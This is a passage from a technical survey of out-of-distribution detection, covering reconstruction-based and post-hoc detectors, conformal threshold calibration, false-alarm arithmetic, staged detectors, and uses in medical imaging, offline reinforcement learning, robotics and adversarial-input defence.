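| NDA++, classifier with synthetic outliers | 59.8 | 76.8 |
| Diffusion reconstruction, squared error and LPIPS | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| Diffusion trajectory | 80.9 | 97.8 |

On near-OOD images, reconstruction beat the better classifier by 16 points, reversing the order seen on everyday photographs. But Abdi and colleagues took the classifier results from an earlier paper, and neither classifier used a large pretrained encoder. Both classifier methods also change how the classifier is trained, so they are related to post-hoc detectors but not strictly post-hoc themselves.

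Ding and colleagues tested pretrained encoders on microscope images of lymph-node tissue, with healthy tissue as ID and tumours as OOD. Nearest neighbours scored 88.4 with Uni, an encoder trained on pathology images, but only 60.8 with DINO, an encoder trained on everyday photographs. Using likelihood instead of nearest neighbours changed either score by at most about one point. A developer with a suitable encoder may therefore not need reconstruction, but a general-purpose encoder may be a poor substitute.

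### What makes the comparisons unfair

A detector may be called "label-free" because its score uses no labels or because no part of the system was trained with them. In Ding and colleagues' tests, nearest neighbours and plain likelihood do not use the labels, but the supervised transformer that produces their features was trained with them. When DINOv2 replaces that transformer, the likelihood score drops by 0.9 points on far-OOD images and 5.4 on near-OOD images. Labels may explain part of the drop, but the encoders also differ in training data and method. A pixel reconstructor trained only on ID images should be compared with the DINOv2 rows, though DINOv2 still has the advantage of training on 142 million outside images.

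Those outside images may include the supposed OOD classes. In MOOD's experiments with ImageNet-30, the OOD datasets included dogs, flowers and food, all of which appear in ImageNet-21k. Training on ImageNet-21k labels raised the AUROC for flowers from 28.6 to 99.9, even before the network was fine-tuned on the ID dataset. Li and colleagues later conceded that detection is nearly trivial when a network has trained on similar images, and they chose MOODv2's test sets to rule this out. One of those sets, ImageNet-O, does not meet that aim because its images come from ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 ID classes. Familiarity with the OOD classes helps if the same classes appear in deployment, but testing on them gives little evidence of how well the detector handles inputs that are also new to the encoder.

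Differences in original image size can make OOD images easier to detect. MOODv2 scored 99.98 with CIFAR-10 as ID and four collections of larger photographs as OOD. Enlarging a 32×32 image to the network's 224×224 input makes it blurry, so a detector could separate the groups by sharpness alone. Barkley and colleagues remove this difference by shrinking every image to 32×32 before enlarging it. The number of ID classes also affects results. *COOkeD* reports a gap of more than 10% in near-OOD detection between 200 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same OOD images.

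Counting network evaluations favours large encoders, because one pass through a transformer with about 300 million parameters counts the same as one pass through a much smaller diffusion model. The encoder's pass adds no computation only if the deployed model is that encoder or already uses its features. Otherwise the encoder is a second network that the developer has to run and store. Reconstruction may also perform worse on a reduced budget, as DDPM-OOD may have done here. Rouzoumka and colleagues control for budget and network, but only among diffusion-based detectors.

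### What the second network adds

Post-hoc scores have a clear advantage over reconstruction error when the deployed model has good features and the OOD inputs are new kinds of object. They take a small fraction of the time to compute, and features trained on many categories respond more to content than to texture. Pixel errors respond more to texture, and *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* describes them as often too sensitive to edges and background, while missing differences in the meaning of the whole image.

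Post-hoc scores can use only the information that the deployed model retains about an input. For example, a model's features might depend only on the shape of the lungs in an X-ray. An X-ray with normal lungs and an unfamiliar implant would then have ordinary features, and no score calculated from them could flag it. A reconstructor trained on the pixels could still reconstruct the implant badly, and the error could reveal it. Detectors lose some or all of this independence from the deployed model if they reconstruct its features or, like READ, use them to compare an image with its reconstruction.

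The quality of post-hoc scores also varies between models with similar reported accuracy, even when they share an architecture. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance averaged 96.0 on one ViT-B/16 and 85.0 on DeiT, another ViT-B/16 that was trained differently. A developer who has to protect an existing model cannot switch to the better one. A separate reconstructor does not depend on the protected model, though its own training can leave other gaps, such as the low errors on house numbers.

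Reconstruction also needs no class labels and works with any type of deployed model, including a regression model, which has no logits. Nearest-neighbour detectors and label-free Mahalanobis distance have the same two advantages if the model provides useful features.

A restored image can also show where an input is unusual. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a diffusion detector that maps the restoration error across a tissue slide. Abdi and colleagues call this localization a key advantage of diffusion reconstruction, though their own trajectory method gives only one score per image.

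Softmax scores, energy scores and distances between whole-image features cannot map which parts of an image are OOD, but detectors that keep a separate feature vector for each region can. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour method that marks individual OOD pixels from such vectors. PatchCore, which located industrial defects far better than MAEDAY, also compares features patch by patch.

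## From score to decision: thresholds, staged checks and uses

Setting the threshold at a high percentile of the calibration scores controls the false-alarm rate and requires no OOD examples, but the share of OOD inputs the detector will catch remains unknown until some arrive.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the operator accepts false alarms on a share α of the ID inputs and has N calibration scores. The exact rule is to sort the scores from low to high and use the one in position

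⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 scores and α = 5%, this is the 476th. A new input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, and 25 of those places lie above the threshold, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.99%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule to set the OOD threshold for a robot's safety filter. The rule also implies a minimum size for the calibration set, which is 19 inputs for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%.

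Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same comparison as a p-value. If high scores are suspicious, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (N + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. Unlike a raw reconstruction error, a p-value of 0.01 has the same meaning for every detector.

However, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and the true false-alarm rate with any one set may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues warn that the p-values can be systematically wrong for anyone working with an "unlucky" set. If the scores are continuous, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters l and N + 1 − l, where l is (N + 1)α rounded down. The table gives the range of true rates across the middle 90% of calibration sets when the target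 is 5%.

| Calibration inputs | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 500 | 3.5% to 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

An unlucky set of 100 calibration inputs could nearly double the number of false alarms, and the excess would persist because the same threshold applies to every later input. A higher threshold reduces this risk. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a target with a chosen probability, for example 5% with 90% probability. With 500 calibration inputs, this example raises the threshold from the 476th-lowest score to the 482nd and lowers the average false-alarm rate to 3.8%, but the detector also misses more OOD inputs.

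### When familiar inputs change

These guarantees assume that new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Updating a hospital scanner's software may break this assumption, even if the patients stay the same. Images from the updated scanner are strictly OOD, but if the deployed model still gives correct results on them, the staff will regard any alarms they trigger as false.

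A small shift in the scores can greatly change the false alarm rate. If the ID scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives 5% false alarms, the rate rises to 12.6% when all the scores increase by half a standard deviation, and to 25.9% when they increase by a full one. If they fall by half a standard deviation, the rate drops to 1.6%, and the detector probably misses more OOD inputs without anyone noticing.

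Operators can track the share of inputs that the detector flags each day. A sudden rise could mean drift or a real influx of OOD inputs, so someone has to inspect a sample to find out which. Recalibrating automatically on recent data is risky because, if OOD inputs have become common, they enter the calibration set and raise the threshold, and the detector gradually stops flagging them.

### Why most alarms can be false

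Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are OOD, and the detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 true alarms on the 100 OOD scans and 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID scans, so only 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each alarm, finding the 95 OOD scans takes nearly 20 hours.

In general, if a share π of the inputs is OOD, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

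πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With the same detector, 68% of alarms are correct when one input in ten is OOD, and 1.9% are correct when one in a thousand is. The AUROC is the same in all three cases. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are OOD, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.96% without missing any more OOD inputs.

An operator who reviews inputs in batches can control the share of false alarms more directly. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, keeps the expected share below a target q when applied to these p-values, on average over calibration sets. For a batch of m inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values from low to high, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the inputs with the k lowest p-values.

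This requires a large calibration set, because with N calibration inputs no p-value can be lower than 1/(N + 1). With 500 calibration inputs, a batch of 10,000 and a target of 20%, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. If the batch contains only 100 OOD inputs, the procedure could easily flag none of them. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the minimum falls to five.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

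A fast detector can examine every input and send only the doubtful ones to a slow detector. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, gives the average cost of such a sequence. If stage i costs cᵢ per input and passes on a share βᵢ, the total is

c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

Suppose the first stage sends 10% of inputs to a diffusion detector that takes 0.28 seconds, the latency of DUO. The second stage adds an average of 28 milliseconds per input. Those sent to it still take the full 0.28 seconds, so staging reduces total computation but not the longest wait.

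Staging also reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. Suppose the first stage sends 90% of OOD inputs and 10% of ID inputs to the second, which has the detection and false-alarm rates from the earlier example. If the two stages err independently, 10,000 inputs produce about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 63% of alarms are correct instead of 16%. The number of missed OOD inputs rises from 5 to about 14. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both detectors may well flag the same ID images.

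*CARE* (Chao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain on time series from eight real-world datasets. A small autoencoder first reconstructs each window of data, and a gate uses the reconstruction errors to estimate how likely the window is to be normal. The gate is trained on windows labelled safe or risky according to the heavy detector's scores. If the gate is confident that a window is normal, the system keeps the small autoencoder's anomaly score; otherwise, the heavy detector scores the window. Because the two models score on different scales, the system converts each score into its position in a log-normal distribution fitted to that model's training scores.

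Chao and colleagues report that this approach ran 2.7 to 4.8 times as fast as the most accurate existing detectors, with competitive accuracy. If the first stage took no time and the comparison were with the same heavy detector, these speeds would mean sending 37% and 21% of the windows to that detector, respectively. In *The Alignment Tax*, the first stage settled 57% of the queries using probabilities that the language model had already computed. The whole sequence required about 72% as much computation as running every detector.

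The second stage never examines an input that the first stage clears, which is a serious weakness if the first stage relies on reconstruction error. The plain autoencoder that restored house numbers better than CIFAR-10 photographs would clear almost all the house numbers if used as the first stage, however good the diffusion detector behind it. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested staged classifiers on clean, familiar data and have largely not explored how reliably these classifiers route shifted data.

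A random audit would limit the harm from inputs that the first stage wrongly clears. Sending 1% of the cleared inputs to the diffusion detector would add about 2.5 milliseconds to the average time per input in the illustration and could reveal types of input that the first stage misses. The operator should also calibrate the stages together. If the second stage receives only 10% of the inputs, a calibration set of 500 leaves about 50 scores for setting its threshold.

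### A challenge entry for medical scans

*Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) describes a two-stage detector built for an international challenge. The organisers provided 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans, along with a few examples containing an artificial sphere of constant brightness.

The first stage looks only for such uniform objects. It counts how many points in the scan have each of 4,096 brightness values and compares the counts with those of the training scans. A sphere of constant brightness produces a spike far above the usual count. If the first stage finds no spike, the second stage does the following:

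1. It adds simplex noise to each two-dimensional slice, up to level 200 of 1,000, and restores the slice with a diffusion model.
2. It stacks the slices and computes the structural similarity between the restored scan and the original at every point.
3. It smooths the resulting map and applies a threshold of 0.5.
4. It flags the whole scan if any point is on the abnormal side of the threshold.

This order saves little computation because every ordinary scan still goes on to the diffusion model. Only the anomalies detected in the less compute-intensive first stage skip it. If each noise level takes one network evaluation, a scan of 256 slices takes 51,200 evaluations. Huijben and colleagues make faster restoration a priority for future work.

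The researchers tested the detector on scans they had altered themselves. It easily detected blurring and uneven brightness but did poorly on stretched anatomy, swapped blocks of tissue and blacked-out slices. They attribute the failures on stretched and swapped anatomy to the model's lack of anatomical awareness. Each slice of a stretched brain may look plausible on its own, and a black slice is probably easy to restore.

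The detector raised no false alarms on unaltered brain scans and flagged 4% of the unaltered abdominal scans. But the validation set contained at most 80 brain scans, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. The noise level was also chosen on the same kind of altered scans that produced the reported results.

### Judging actions in offline reinforcement learning

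In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In the offline version, it learns only from recorded experience. It may therefore overestimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, and it cannot correct the error by trying them. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reconstruction error to find such actions during training.

Their method, DOSER, uses one diffusion model for states, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints, and another for the actions recorded in each state. The score of a state or action is its one-step restoration error. The threshold is a percentile of the errors on the recorded data, between the 60th and the 99th depending on the task. At the 60th percentile, 40% of the recorded actions count as OOD, so the choice of threshold controls how cautious the training is.

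An OOD action is not always bad, so DOSER uses another network to predict the state the action would lead to. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one reached by the best familiar action, DOSER raises the action's estimated value. Otherwise, it pushes the estimate towards the lowest possible value.

To test detection alone, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile and added noise to the actions in 5,000 recorded state-action pairs. The detector flagged 43 of the 5,000 unaltered pairs. The table shows the results for the altered pairs.

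| Noise added to the action | AUROC | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 96.6% |
| 5.0 | 1.000 | 100% |

At the lowest noise, the detector missed 42% of the altered pairs despite an AUROC of 0.964. The test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered pairs, and 98.5% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of the pairs were altered, 41% of the alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

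The test also favours the method. Reconstruction error tends to fail when OOD data are simpler than ID data, but adding noise makes actions more varied than the recorded ones. The unaltered pairs came from the dataset used to train the diffusion model, which may have lowered their errors.

DOSER performed slightly better than the best earlier method, averaging 93.2 compared with 93.0 over nine simulated walking and running tasks. A version that penalized every OOD action equally averaged 91.6, so detection accounts for most of the performance, and distinguishing good OOD actions from bad ones adds 1.6 points. That distinction depends on accurate predictions of the next state. When Wang and colleagues used a poorly trained predictor, DOSER scored lower on one task than the version with the uniform penalty.

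### Alarms over a whole robot run

A detector monitoring a robot in operation has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) treats detecting robot failures, such as a part slipping out of the gripper, as an OOD detection problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a successful run as correct only if the detector raises no warning during it, and measures how early a warning comes in a failed run.

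A threshold based on the scores of single moments is unreliable. If each of 100 moments in a run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs would contain at least one. The real figure may be lower because successive moments are usually similar. A better choice is to record the highest score in each successful calibration run and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores.

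Computation is another obstacle. Some robot controllers are diffusion models that generate actions by removing noise in many steps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that this makes existing OOD detectors hard to apply to them directly.

### Inputs that an attacker has altered

An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. A threshold's false-alarm rate still holds for unaltered images, but the detection rate measured on one set of attacks may not apply to another, because the attacker can look for changes that the detector misses.

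Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, developed a detector called DRAM for this problem. It uses a masked autoencoder trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs, which tends to make larger errors on altered images. DRAM compares the errors of new images with those of clean ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, F_new and F_clean:

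K = max over e of |F_new(e) − F_clean(e)|.

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, DRAM detected an average of 82% of altered samples across eight attacks, with rates for individual attacks from 57% to 98%. The best competing method, based on predicting how far an image has been rotated, averaged 74%. That false-alarm rate is high for routine use, because if 1% of images were altered, only about 4% of alarms would be correct detections.

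The statistical test works best on groups of images. With a large clean sample and a 20% false-alarm rate, the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 1.07/√m for m new images, which is 0.34 for ten and 0.11 for a hundred. With a single new image, it only checks whether the error is unusually high or low. Tsai and colleagues collected errors in batches but do not state how many went into each test, so it is unclear whether the 82% applies to images tested one at a time. An attacker can also easily evade a group test by altering only a few images. One altered image among a hundred can change the distribution by at most 0.01, which is far too little to trigger an alarm.

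DRAM can also repair some images by adjusting them slightly to reduce the reconstruction error. On an ordinary classifier, this raised accuracy under attack from 0–9% to 13–42%, depending on the attack, so most of the adjusted images were still misclassified.

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to deceive it and the classifier at the same time. Tsai and colleagues claim that DRAM withstands such attacks. In their experiment, the more an attack was tuned to keep the reconstruction error low, the less it harmed the classifier. This suggests that the two aims conflict, but the researchers reported the classifier's accuracy and not how often DRAM detected these attacks. An attack that partly achieved both aims might still succeed often enough to matter. The result is also weak support for a general claim of robustness because DRAM's own designers ran the experiment and tried one type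 of combined attack.

*MedFedPure*, by Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025), adds a diffusion model as a second stage. It protects classifiers that several hospitals train together without sharing their scans (federated learning). A masked autoencoder at each hospital scores incoming scans by reconstruction error. Scans with the highest errors go to the diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it to erase the alteration, using more removal steps for higher errors. The cleaned scans then go to the classifier, and the other scans go there directly.

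On Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain scans with and without tumours, accuracy under attack was 87.3%, compared with 49.5% for an earlier federated defence. Accuracy on unaltered scans was 97.7%, slightly below the earlier system's 98.3%. The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear, because accuracy under attack is 69.13% in the text but 51.43% in the table.

MedFedPure ranks the scores in each dataset and flags a fixed share, 18% for the brain scans and 5% for CIFAR-10, instead of using a calibrated threshold. It therefore sends the same number of images for cleaning whether none or all have been altered. Ranking also requires a group of scans, so a hospital that receives them one at a time would need to compare each scan's score with stored scores, which amounts to an ordinary percentile threshold.

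Cleaning a fixed 18% of the images can correct at most 18% of the answers, so it is hard to explain why accuracy under attack was 38 points higher than with the earlier defence. If the 18% applied to the attacked scans alone, more than half of the difference must have come from something else, perhaps the classifier. Karami and colleagues don't report a detection rate for the masked autoencoder or any running times, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.
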